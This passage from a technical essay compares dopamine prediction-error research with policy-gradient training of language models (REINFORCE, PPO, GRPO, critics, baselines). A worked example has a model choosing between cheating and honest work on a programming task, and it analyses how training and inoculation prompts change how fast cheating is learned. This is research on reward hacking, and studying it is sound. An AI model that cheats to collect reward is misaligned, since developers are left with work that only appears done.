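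*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) uses temporal-difference learning to explain behavior in the same kind of experiment. It proposes that brief dopamine signals may drive anticipatory licking directly, as well as updating learned values. If so, licking is a less reliable guide to what an animal predicts than researchers assume in many of these experiments.

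### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, question a different part of the standard account. A temporal-difference learner estimates how much reward to expect and uses those estimates to guide its actions. Another kind of learner adjusts its policy directly, according to how well its actions turn out. Coddington and colleagues propose a model of this second kind, in which a performance error determines the direction of each policy change and dopamine determines only its size.

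In training, thirsty mice heard a tone and received sweetened water a second later. The water came whatever they did, but they learned to collect it faster, partly by starting to lick before it arrived. The model's performance error compares how quickly a mouse collected the water with how quickly it was expected to.

The two accounts predict different effects of extra dopamine after a disappointing trial. Suppose the prediction error is −0.2. If dopamine represents the error, a burst that adds 0.5 changes it to +0.3, and the mouse should repeat its action. If dopamine sets the learning rate, doubling that rate makes the mouse learn twice as much from the −0.2 error, so it should shift away from that action even faster.

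Coddington and colleagues tested this by stimulating dopamine neurons for 0.15 seconds as the water arrived, which roughly doubled the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance. By the model's estimate, performance errors on those trials were negative on average, because a well-prepared mouse has more room to do worse than expected than to do better. Six other mice received it only on trials when they had not licked in advance, when the errors tended to be positive. The stimulation made the first group lick less in advance and the second group lick more. The researchers also simulated models in which dopamine was an error or a simple reinforcer, and none of these produced both effects.

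The effect depended on the strength of the stimulation. When the researchers used half-second bursts at higher power, stimulation after advance licking increased the licking instead. They also paired a flash of light with stimulation over five sessions. The flash came to trigger its own dopamine response when the bursts were about five times the size of a natural reward response, but not when they were close to natural size. This is a reason for caution about the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, who stimulated for a full second and did not match the resulting dopamine response to the rats' natural ones, because rats may learn from strong stimulation in a way that they do not from ordinary bursts.

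This account ties dopamine more closely to the animal's own behavior than the others considered here. The modeled signal combines the start of licking with the sensory effect of the water, so it is smaller if the mouse is already licking, but it does not measure how improbable the licking was.

The test groups were small, and other evidence suggests that dopamine does not carry the learning rate. Animals learn faster when conditions keep changing, so if dopamine carried the learning rate, it should reflect this faster learning. Mah, Golden and Constantinople tested this in *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* and found that dopamine encodes the error independently of the rate.

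### A circuit that subtracts

The resemblance between dopamine activity and a reward prediction error is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, according to Dudhabhate and Costa, but it does not hold for all dopamine neurons. It is clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the error in the simplest model is zero. Theorists can explain this rise by assuming that value increases more and more steeply near the goal. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it.

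The strongest recent support for the framework comes from the brain's wiring. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes work in mice by Campbell, Uchida and colleagues, who looked for the neurons that compute the error. Natural rewards activate much of the brain, so the researchers instead presented an odor and then directly stimulated dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens. As the mice learned, D1 medium spiny neurons there became more active in response to the odor, as they do when an odor signals a real reward.

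The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst, followed after a short delay by inhibition. This delayed inhibition subtracts the recent signal from the current one. If the D1 neurons carry value, the result is approximately V(next) − V(now), which is the temporal-difference error without the current reward. The relative strength of the excitation and the inhibition could act as the discount factor. Untrained mice showed the same pattern, so the circuit seems able to do the subtraction before any learning.

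Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, accepts that the study identifies a circuit for this computation. But he told Mesa that the study does not entirely rule out his model, which also involves a difference between present and previous values. Costa pointed out that the researchers measured changes in the mice's facial expressions and did not show that stimulating the circuit alters their choices. According to the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, it is still unclear how the brain determines the value of a reward.

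## Advantage and baselines in policy-gradient training

Temporal-difference learning improves a learner's estimates of future reward. Reinforcement learning for a language model must also change the policy, the model's token probabilities. The usual tool is a policy gradient, and the basic version is REINFORCE, a family of rules that Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The learner samples an action, receives a reward and changes its parameters by

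update = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(action)

The policy-gradient update multiplies the reward minus a baseline by the gradient of the action's log-probability. The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected reward, so the difference resembles a reward prediction error. The log-probability gradient is the same one used in supervised fine-tuning, and its size reflects likelihood surprise because it tends to shrink as the action becomes more likely. This gradient always points toward making the action more likely, but the update makes the action less likely when the reward is below the baseline.

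Williams's simplest example is a network unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Call its output y, the reward r and a running average of past rewards r̄. The update for the weight on an input x is then

update = learning rate × (r − r̄) × (y − p) × x

Both brackets subtract an expectation from an observation, which is the reward in r − r̄ and the unit's own output in y − p. The running average r̄ follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule for a single cue, since each new reward moves it a fixed fraction of the way toward that reward. Williams also describes a variant that replaces p with a running average of the unit's recent outputs. This variant generally learned faster and more reliably, but it measures an output's surprise against the unit's recent behavior instead of the output's current probability.

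### Why the baseline drops out of the average

Suppose the baseline b can depend on the situation but not on which action the learner happens to take. For an action a, the baseline contributes −b × ∇log π(a) to the update, where ∇ means "gradient of". The learner takes action a with probability π(a), so the average contribution is −b times

sum of π(a) ∇log π(a) = sum of ∇π(a) = ∇[sum of π(a)] = ∇1 = 0

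The first step works because the gradient of log π(a) is the gradient of π(a) divided by π(a), and the last works because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters. Any such baseline therefore gives the same average update, although individual updates can differ greatly.

Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability, and they earn rewards of 101 and 99. The log-probability gradient with respect to the better answer's logit is 0.5 when the model samples that answer and −0.5 when it samples the other. Without a baseline, the product of reward and gradient is either 50.5 or −49.5, which averages 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the reward makes the product 0.5 every time, which removes the noise without changing the average.

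In value learning, by contrast, subtracting the prediction from the reward stops learning once the reward is fully predicted. Without the subtraction, the prediction would rise with every reward, without limit. A policy-gradient learner with no baseline also keeps changing its parameters after fully predictable rewards, but those changes cancel on average.

The average update depends on the relation between actions and rewards. Williams describes REINFORCE as essentially measuring the correlation between variations in behavior and variations in reward. If every answer earns the same reward, whether 0 or 100, there is no correlation and the average update is zero. This cancellation does not occur in supervised fine-tuning, because the responses come from a dataset and not from the model's own probabilities. Giving them all a weight of 1 still moves the model toward them.

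### Baselines and the course of learning

In practice, a learner takes one noisy step at a time instead of following the average update, and each step changes which actions it is likely to sample next. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline can therefore affect which policy the learner ends up with, even when the amount of noise is the same.

Chung and colleagues trained a learner to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At first, it chose the worst action about 88 percent of the time. They compared two baselines, 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimizes noise, so that the updates were equally noisy. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while every run with the higher baseline ended at the best action. A low baseline makes reward minus baseline positive more often, so the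 learner tends to repeat the action it just took, while a high baseline makes it more likely to try another. Chung and colleagues also proved that, in this problem, the baseline with the least noise can leave the learner stuck on an inferior action, whereas a noisier one leads to the best action with probability 1.

In a follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Mei and colleagues proved that using the expected reward as a baseline leads the learner to the best action with probability 1, given suitable learning rates. This holds even though the noise is unbounded with or without the baseline. In their analysis, the baseline mainly makes the updates less aggressive. Without it, any positive reward entrenches the action that earned it, even if other actions would have earned more.

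These proofs concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability. Chung and colleagues saw similar tendencies with the ordinary policy gradient, but the risk of getting stuck forever may be smaller there. The effect of likelihood on an update also depends on the algorithm. With the ordinary policy gradient, the change to the logit of a nearly certain action shrinks toward zero. The division in the natural policy gradient prevents this, although the reward term is the same in both algorithms.

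### From advantage to temporal-difference error

The most common baseline in theory is the value of the current state, V(s). Write Q(s, a) for the reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

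The temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), estimates the advantage. Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so the average of δ over everything that might follow action a is Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage. A single error also includes luck. If the weekly lottery player were certain to buy a ticket, buying would have an advantage of exactly zero, even in a week when the ticket won, because V(s) would not include any other choice.

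Text generation has no such luck between one token and the next, because the next state is simply the existing text plus the new token. With exact values and no discounting, the temporal-difference error at each step therefore equals the token's advantage. (At the last token this also requires that the same answer always gets the same score.)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, describe a common setup in which an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and no reward comes before the last token. The value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will go on to complete it correctly, and the temporal-difference error of any token before the last is the change in that probability. Using Bayes' rule, they derive a formula for the change in terms of log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log [p / (1 − p)]:

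log-odds after the token − log-odds before it = log [ P(token given success) / P(token given failure) ]

The two probabilities on the right describe how often the model would write this token at this point in answers that turn out correct and in answers that turn out wrong. A token that is equally rare in both has high likelihood surprise but zero temporal-difference error, because it leaves the chance of success unchanged. Another token that is just as rare overall could have a large positive or negative error if it appeared much more often in one group than in the other. A token that the model was almost certain to write, however, can change the value only slightly, because the value before it already took that token into account.

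### What PPO computes

Developers do not know the exact values, and estimating them by generating many continuations of every partial answer would take a lot of computation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict them. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic predicts the value at every position in a response in a single pass. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the rewards that followed. It continues after each batch of responses because the expected reward changes as the policy changes.

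PPO then combines the critic's temporal-difference errors using generalized advantage estimation:

advantage estimate at token t = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. If λ is 0, the estimate is the temporal-difference error of that one step. If γ and λ are both 1, as in the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. What remains is

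advantage estimate at token t = final reward − V(text before token t)

This estimate is a reward prediction error for the rest of the answer. The estimates for two neighboring tokens differ by the change in value between them, so they still contain the step-by-step information if the critic is accurate.

For each token, PPO maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the advantage estimate, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the response. The clip function limits ρ to the stated range. At the start of an update ρ is 1, and the gradient is A times the log-probability gradient, as in REINFORCE. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability has risen by more than 20 percent. This keeps one batch of responses from changing the policy too much.

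### What GRPO computes

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. Yang and colleagues, who proved the bounds on gradient size, cite savings of 50 percent in memory and more than 60 percent in the time per training step. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the estimate of expected reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give the formula as

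advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers, which earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73. If six are correct, the advantage is (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about 0.58. A correct answer counts for less when the model usually succeeds, just as an expected reward produces a smaller reward prediction error. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

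The group mean does not quite meet the condition in the baseline proof, because it includes the reward of the answer being evaluated. Subtracting the mean of all eight rewards gives exactly 7/8 of what subtracting the mean of the other seven would give, so including that reward only makes the average update slightly smaller.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a bigger departure from a reward prediction error. If an experimenter doubles every reward, the error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule doubles once the expectations have adjusted, but the GRPO advantages stay the same. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

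GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The probability of success, estimated from repeated continuations, dropped by 0.992 across that claim. An accurate temporal-difference error would therefore assign nearly all the blame to that claim, whereas GRPO, if the final answer is wrong, gives the correct steps the same negative advantage as the mistake.

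Deng and colleagues measured these differences more systematically by replacing one token at a time with the most probable alternative, generating 32 continuations from each version and comparing how often the answers were correct. Replacing uncertain tokens changed accuracy considerably near the beginning of an answer but had little effect near the end.

A uniform advantage can still teach a model which tokens help. The group mean is essentially a baseline that does not depend on the token, so the proof applies at every position. Setting aside clipping and the division by the standard deviation, the average update over many answers points in the same direction as it would with exact temporal-difference errors. A correct step loses some probability when it appears in a wrong answer but gains it in other answers where it leads to success. The updates are noisier, however, and the noise grows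 with answer length. Williams's version of REINFORCE for end-of-episode rewards also spreads credit and blame evenly over time, and he reported that it was especially slow.

### How well critics track value

PPO avoids this noise only if its critic can tell which steps help, and recent tests are discouraging. Wang and colleagues examined a critic for Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model, during training on mathematics problems. They generated 128 continuations at each of nine points in a response to estimate the true probability of success, then checked whether the critic had correctly predicted a rise or a fall between neighboring points. It was right 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last, no better than chance. For the false claim about x = 0, it predicted a rise of 0.036.

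Many of the true changes may be so small that their estimated direction is mostly chance. So in a separate test with a fixed policy, the researchers also looked at only the changes larger than the noise in the estimates. A standard critic was still right just 51 percent of the time on these changes.

The paper's own method, TPPO, uses the log-odds formula. Its critic outputs an increment at each token and sums the increments to get the value. In the fixed-policy test, this raised accuracy on the larger changes only to 54 percent. Yet TPPO averaged 45.9 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5 percent for PPO. Better tracking of individual steps probably does not explain the whole gain. Later in training, TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's, so the critic had become better at judging whether an answer was likely to beat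 expectations overall. GRPO scored 38.5 percent, slightly more than PPO, as one might expect if an ordinary critic adds little useful information about individual steps.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, report a critic that looks much better. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model on long tasks in a computer terminal, with one attempt at each task per training step, so there was no group mean to subtract. They measured the critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for predictions that add noise when subtracted. They trained the critic before the policy began to change, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this preparation, explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps, though that run also used different tasks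 and a different reward.

The two results can both be right. In the T1 project, the reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20, and tasks have from a few to about 35 tests. A critic could therefore explain much of the variance by identifying which tasks have many tests, without predicting which commands improve the chances of passing them. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate for the critic raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11 but the reward stayed flat, so a better critic did not guarantee a better policy.

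The language model itself may already contain some of the missing information. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) recovers information about value from the model's internal states and uses it to estimate a baseline. But its test of prediction accuracy used a prompt-level critic, so it does not show that a model tracks value from token to token.

PPO includes a temporal-difference error by design, but in current language-model training, the number used for that error can be a poor estimate of how much a particular token helped.

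### When rewards hardly vary

Even a perfect critic cannot produce learning if all the answers a model is likely to give earn about the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any single prompt

size of the average gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer, and J is the most that a small parameter change can move the logits. The standard deviation is the square root of the average of (reward − expected reward)² over the model's own answers, so it measures the typical size of the reward prediction error for the whole answer. If these errors are all small, the average gradient must be small, even when the expected reward is far below what the model could achieve. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

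In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient generally stays large until the model fits the examples. Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested this difference with classifiers that had few possible outputs, so they could compute the average gradient exactly and rule out sampling error. They first trained each classifier to spread its probability over several labels. For some inputs, they then made a label outside that set the only correct one, so nearly all of the classifier's likely outputs earned the same low reward. Reinforcement learning made very slow progress on these inputs, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward.

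They found the same problem in three of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the variation in an input's reward before training had a correlation of 0.48 with the change in its average reward from reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 with the change from supervised fine-tuning. After a short supervised phase with 1 percent of the labeled inputs and 40 percent of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase.

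*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which are networks that score answers in place of people. It proves that a language model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if the answers the language model is likely to give get nearly equal scores. It can learn faster from a less accurate reward model that scores those answers further apart. Experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters supported this. The same reward model can also suit one language model and not another, because the two give different answers.

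Variation here means variation in the reward, which is separate from the noise in gradient estimates that baselines reduce. Subtracting a baseline shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, but it cannot create differences in a group whose rewards are all equal. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 99 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain only failures.

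Low variation in reward is also different from high likelihood. If a model gives one answer nearly all the probability, its rewards can hardly vary. Razin, Zhou and colleagues treat this as a special case of their theorem, but consider it unlikely to be the usual problem for language models, which rarely concentrate so heavily on one complete answer. A model could also spread its probability evenly over a thousand different wrong answers. Each would then have a surprisal of 6.9 nats, and supervised fine-tuning on any one of them could produce a large gradient. But all of them earn zero, which is the reward expected from the model's record, so reinforcement learning does not favor any of them over the others.

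## A worked comparison of the two quantities

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a programming problem. With probability p it cheats and earns a reward of 1, and otherwise it works honestly and earns r₀. Real answers are long strings of tokens, but treating each one as a single action makes it possible to calculate everything exactly.

The expected reward is p + (1 − p)r₀. With this as the baseline,

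advantage of cheating = 1 − p − (1 − p)r₀ = (1 − p)(1 − r₀)

Both rewards are certain, so this is also the reward prediction error when the model cheats. The error shrinks as cheating becomes more likely, because the expected reward moves closer to the reward for cheating. It also shrinks as the reward for honest work approaches the reward for cheating.

The gradient of the cheat's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. Call this the likelihood factor. Supervised fine-tuning on a cheat raises the cheat's logit by the learning rate times the likelihood factor, and r₀ has no effect. A policy gradient multiplies the likelihood factor by the advantage, so a sampled cheat changes its own logit by

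learning rate × (1 − p)(1 − r₀) × (1 − p)

The term 1 − p appears twice, for unrelated reasons. One copy comes from averaging the reward over the model's answers, and the other comes from the softmax.

### When honest work earns nothing

If r₀ = 0, the advantage of cheating is 1 − p, which equals the likelihood factor. Someone who studied only this case could reasonably conclude that likelihood surprise and reward prediction error are the same thing. The table gives the values for a learning rate of 1.

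| Probability of cheating, p | Supervised factor | Advantage of cheating | Update per sampled cheat | Average on-policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The last column is the average change in the cheat's logit over all the answers the model might sample, including honest ones. An honest answer has an advantage of −p, and its log-probability gradient with respect to the cheat's logit is also −p, so it raises that logit by p². Weighting each answer by how often it occurs gives

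p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Cheats account for 99 percent of this average at p = 0.01, while at p = 0.99 the rare honest answers account for 99 percent of it, because training makes them less likely and so raises the probability of cheating by the same amount. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) obtain the same expression in *Don't Let Gains FADE* for any reward that is either 0 or 1. With a mean baseline, successes get a weight of 1 − p and failures −p, so reinforcement learning concentrates on problems the model solves about half the time.

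Suppose an inoculation prompt raises the probability of cheating from 1 to 50 percent. The supervised gradient and the advantage both roughly halve, but the average on-policy update becomes 25 times as large. Although each sampled cheat changes the logit only about a quarter as much, the model samples 50 times as many cheats, and honest answers now contribute as much to the update as cheats do. Learning speeds up even though both kinds of surprise decrease, which fits experiments, discussed later, in which prompts made models learn to cheat faster.

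*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives this difference for a learner that must match its action to the context. If the probability of the right action is u, learning is proportional to 1 − u under supervised training and to u(1 − u) under REINFORCE. The extra factor of u appears because the learner generates its own training data. In the paper's experiments, this factor led to long plateaus when the learner had to master several contexts with shared parameters. The plateaus disappeared when the learner trained on actions chosen uniformly at random.

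The extra factor also changes how training time is divided between the early and late stages. With a learning rate of 0.1 and r₀ = 0, on-policy training that follows the average update takes about 541 samples to raise the probability of cheating from 1 to 50 percent and another 541 to reach 99 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on cheats takes about 28 examples to reach 50 percent and another 513 to reach 99 percent. A prompt that lets the model start at 50 percent would therefore shorten on-policy training by half but supervised training by only about 5 percent. These figures apply to behavior under the training prompt and do not measure how much of it would remain without the prompt.

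### Do unlikely tokens get large or small updates?

The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict in research on language models. Yang and colleagues found that low-probability tokens dominate updates in reinforcement learning and proposed giving them less weight. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) states that correct responses with low likelihood receive "infrequent and small updates" and proposes concentrating on problems that the model usually fails.

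Yang and colleagues are describing the gradient from a token that the model has already sampled. Nguyen and colleagues are describing the average over everything the model might sample, which they write as

advantage × π × gradient of log π

The factor π is how often the model samples the response. In the example with r₀ = 0 and p = 0.01, a cheat changes its logit by 0.9801 when it occurs, but only one answer in a hundred is a cheat, so cheats contribute 0.0098 to the average. Once a response has been sampled, multiplying its update by π would count its rarity twice.

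*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses a general form of the average, in which each option's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. In one example, three options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so the expected reward is 0.149. The best option has the largest advantage, 0.851, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.0085. The second-best option has an advantage of 0.751, but its logit rises at 0.038, more than four times as fast, because the learner chooses it five times as often. From this starting point, the standard policy gradient moved toward an inferior option and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

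Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 24.0 percent of the Minerva benchmark problems on a single attempt, up from 16.8 percent. But the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.7 to 65.1 percent. They attribute such losses partly to the factor π, which favors answers that are already common, and partly to interference, where learning to solve some problems makes correct answers to others less likely.

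Rare tokens can together contribute most of a total even when each one contributes little on average. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026) found in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* that low-probability tokens accounted for most of the total size of the gradients in a training step, even though the model sampled them infrequently. This can happen because some positions in a text have no likely token. Suppose that at nine positions in ten the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and at the tenth it chooses among ten tokens with probability 0.1 each. If each token counts for its likelihood factor times the frequency with which the model samples it, tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less supply about 92 percent of the total.

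*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Tokens with probabilities below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as long as the full gradient, while tokens above 0.8 produced one half as long as the full gradient. One group's gradient can be longer than the full gradient if gradients from different tokens partly cancel when added together, or if each figure is an average over its own group of tokens.

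Whether an update counts as large also depends on whether one measures the logit or the probability. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, derive the change in a sampled token's probability after a small step. With two options, it is

change in probability ≈ learning rate × advantage × 2p(1 − p)²

With r₀ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, one sampled cheat raises a probability of 0.01 to about 0.012 and a probability of 0.5 to about 0.5125. The rarer cheat's probability changes less, even though its logit changes far more. The change in probability per sampled cheat is greatest when p is 0.25.

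This comparison doesn't determine whether developers should strengthen or weaken the updates from unlikely tokens. Yang and colleagues improved a three-billion-parameter model's performance on logic puzzles by 35.9 percent when they gave unlikely tokens less weight. The Qwen team gave them more weight and also reported gains over a strong existing method. When the team prevented a mathematics model from sampling its least likely tokens during training, its performance dropped substantially. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that the two approaches are compatible because unlikely tokens help a model explore but can make training unstable if they have too much influence. That seems plausible, and the best balance may well differ between tasks.

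### Changing the reward without changing the likelihood

In the table, the advantage matches the likelihood factor only because honest work gets a reward of 0. If honest work also gets a reward of 1, the advantage of cheating is zero at every p. A cheat with a probability of 0.01 still has a surprisal of 4.61 nats and a likelihood factor of 0.99, but it produces no reward prediction error. Supervised fine-tuning on that cheat would raise its logit by 0.99 times the learning rate, while a policy gradient with an exact baseline would leave the logit unchanged.

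The two quantities differ more under other payoffs. At p = 0.01, the advantage of cheating is 0.099 if honest work earns 0.9 and −0.99 if it earns 2, while the likelihood factor for cheating is 0.99 in both cases. When honest work earns 2, reinforcement learning makes the cheat less likely, but supervised fine-tuning on the cheat makes it more likely.

An action can also be very likely and still lead to a surprising reward. Suppose a model takes one action 95 percent of the time. That action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and so does every alternative. The expected reward is therefore 0.1 whatever the model does. The reward prediction error is +0.9 when the action is rewarded and −0.1 when it is not, but the likelihood factor is 0.05 in both cases.

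With a learning rate of 1, a payment raises the action's logit by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and a non-payment lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Non-payments are nine times as common, so these changes cancel on average, as they should for an action that is no better than the alternatives.

Some recent learning rules use advantage and surprisal as separate inputs. Osband (2026) observes in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that standard policy gradients weight each action by its advantage, however likely the action was. Osband's rule multiplies the usual update by a number between 0 and 1, computed from "delight", the product of advantage and surprisal. Large positive delight leaves the update almost unchanged, and large negative delight nearly removes it.

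In the two-answer example with r₀ = 0, a cheat with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61 and an advantage of 0.99, so its delight is 0.99 × 4.61 = 4.56. At the rule's standard setting, the model keeps 99 percent of the update. If honest work instead earns 1 and cheating earns nothing, the cheat has the same surprisal, but its advantage is −0.99 and its delight is −4.56, so the model keeps only 1 percent of the update.

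Mei and Osband show that the rule needs both the advantage and surprisal. When a policy almost always chooses an inferior option, a rule that used only the advantage would give rare, harmful actions so much weight that the best option would no longer be guaranteed to become more likely relative to the common one. Including surprisal makes the influence of these harmful actions negligible as they become rarer. The guarantees apply when each situation has its own parameters, but the paper gives a counterexample for learners that share parameters between situations, as language models do.

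### Groups of eight

GRPO estimates the expected reward from a group of answers, subtracts it from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that in the two-answer example with r₀ = 0, if a share q of the group's answers are cheats, each cheat has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each honest answer has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)). The table gives these advantages for groups of eight and the resulting change in the cheat's logit, for a learning rate of 1 and an update averaged over the eight answers.

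| Cheats in the group | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest answer | Change in the cheat's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

Some implementations, including the one Nguyen and colleagues use, divide by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation. This would give 2.47 for a single cheat and 0.35 for each of seven.

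A single cheat in a group gets a much larger advantage than each of seven cheats, as one would expect of a measure of surprise. But the formula uses the number of cheats in the group and leaves out the model's own probability of cheating. If the model cheats half the time, about 3 percent of groups will contain exactly one cheat, and that cheat will still get an advantage of 2.65.

The change in the logit is the same for one cheat as for seven. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general result that explains this. For rewards of 0 or 1, and before any clipping,

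update for a group = standard deviation of its rewards × (average gradient of rewarded answers − average gradient of unrewarded answers)

With only two possible answers and a probability p of cheating, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the cheat's logit is 1 − p for every cheat and −p for every honest answer. The difference is always 1, so the likelihood factor drops out of the update for a given group. The probability of cheating affects only how many cheats a group is likely to contain.

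If the probability of cheating, p, is 0.01, about 92 percent of groups contain no cheats and produce no update. At p = 0.99, about 92 percent contain only cheats and also produce no update. At p = 0.5, fewer than 1 percent of groups are unanimous. Averaged over all groups, the update to the cheat's logit is about 0.026 at p = 0.01 and 0.46 at p = 0.5, so an inoculation prompt that raised cheating from 1 to 50 percent would make the average GRPO update about 18 times as large. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be 25 times as large, as with an exact baseline. The division reduces the ratio because it gives relatively more weight to nearly unanimous groups.

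Unanimous groups are also common in practice. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous, based on Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems that it had attempted 64 times each. They also simulated training on 6,000 problems with two possible outcomes each, starting from these success rates. After 150 training steps, the average success rate on the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

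Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gain from cheating from the result. If honest work earns 0.9 instead of 0, the exact advantage of cheating falls to a tenth. In GRPO, the standard deviation also falls to a tenth, so one cheat among eight answers still gets an advantage of 2.65. For any honest reward r₀ below 1, the GRPO advantage depends only on the number of cheats in the group, which makes it even easier to mistake for a measure of likelihood. If honest work earns exactly 1, every advantage is zero. If it earns 1.1, the single cheat gets −2.65.

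## Cases in which likelihood and reward coincide

In the two-answer example, the likelihood factor equaled the advantage of cheating only because honest work earned nothing. That payoff was arbitrary, so someone who thinks the two kinds of surprise are the same could reply that the example used the wrong reward, and that a better definition of reward might make the equality hold for every output. Researchers have brought likelihood and reward together in several ways, through both mathematical reinterpretations and working training methods.

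### Rewarding a match with the example

In the simplest case, the model gets a reward of 1 if the token it samples matches the next token in the training text, and 0 otherwise. If the model assigns probability π to the training token, its expected reward is also π. The reward prediction error is then 1 − π for a match and −π for a mismatch. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for whole answers, where the probability of a reference answer is the average reward for matching it.

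The error on a match then equals the likelihood factor for every token, so a prompt that made a cheat more likely would also shrink the error for reproducing it.

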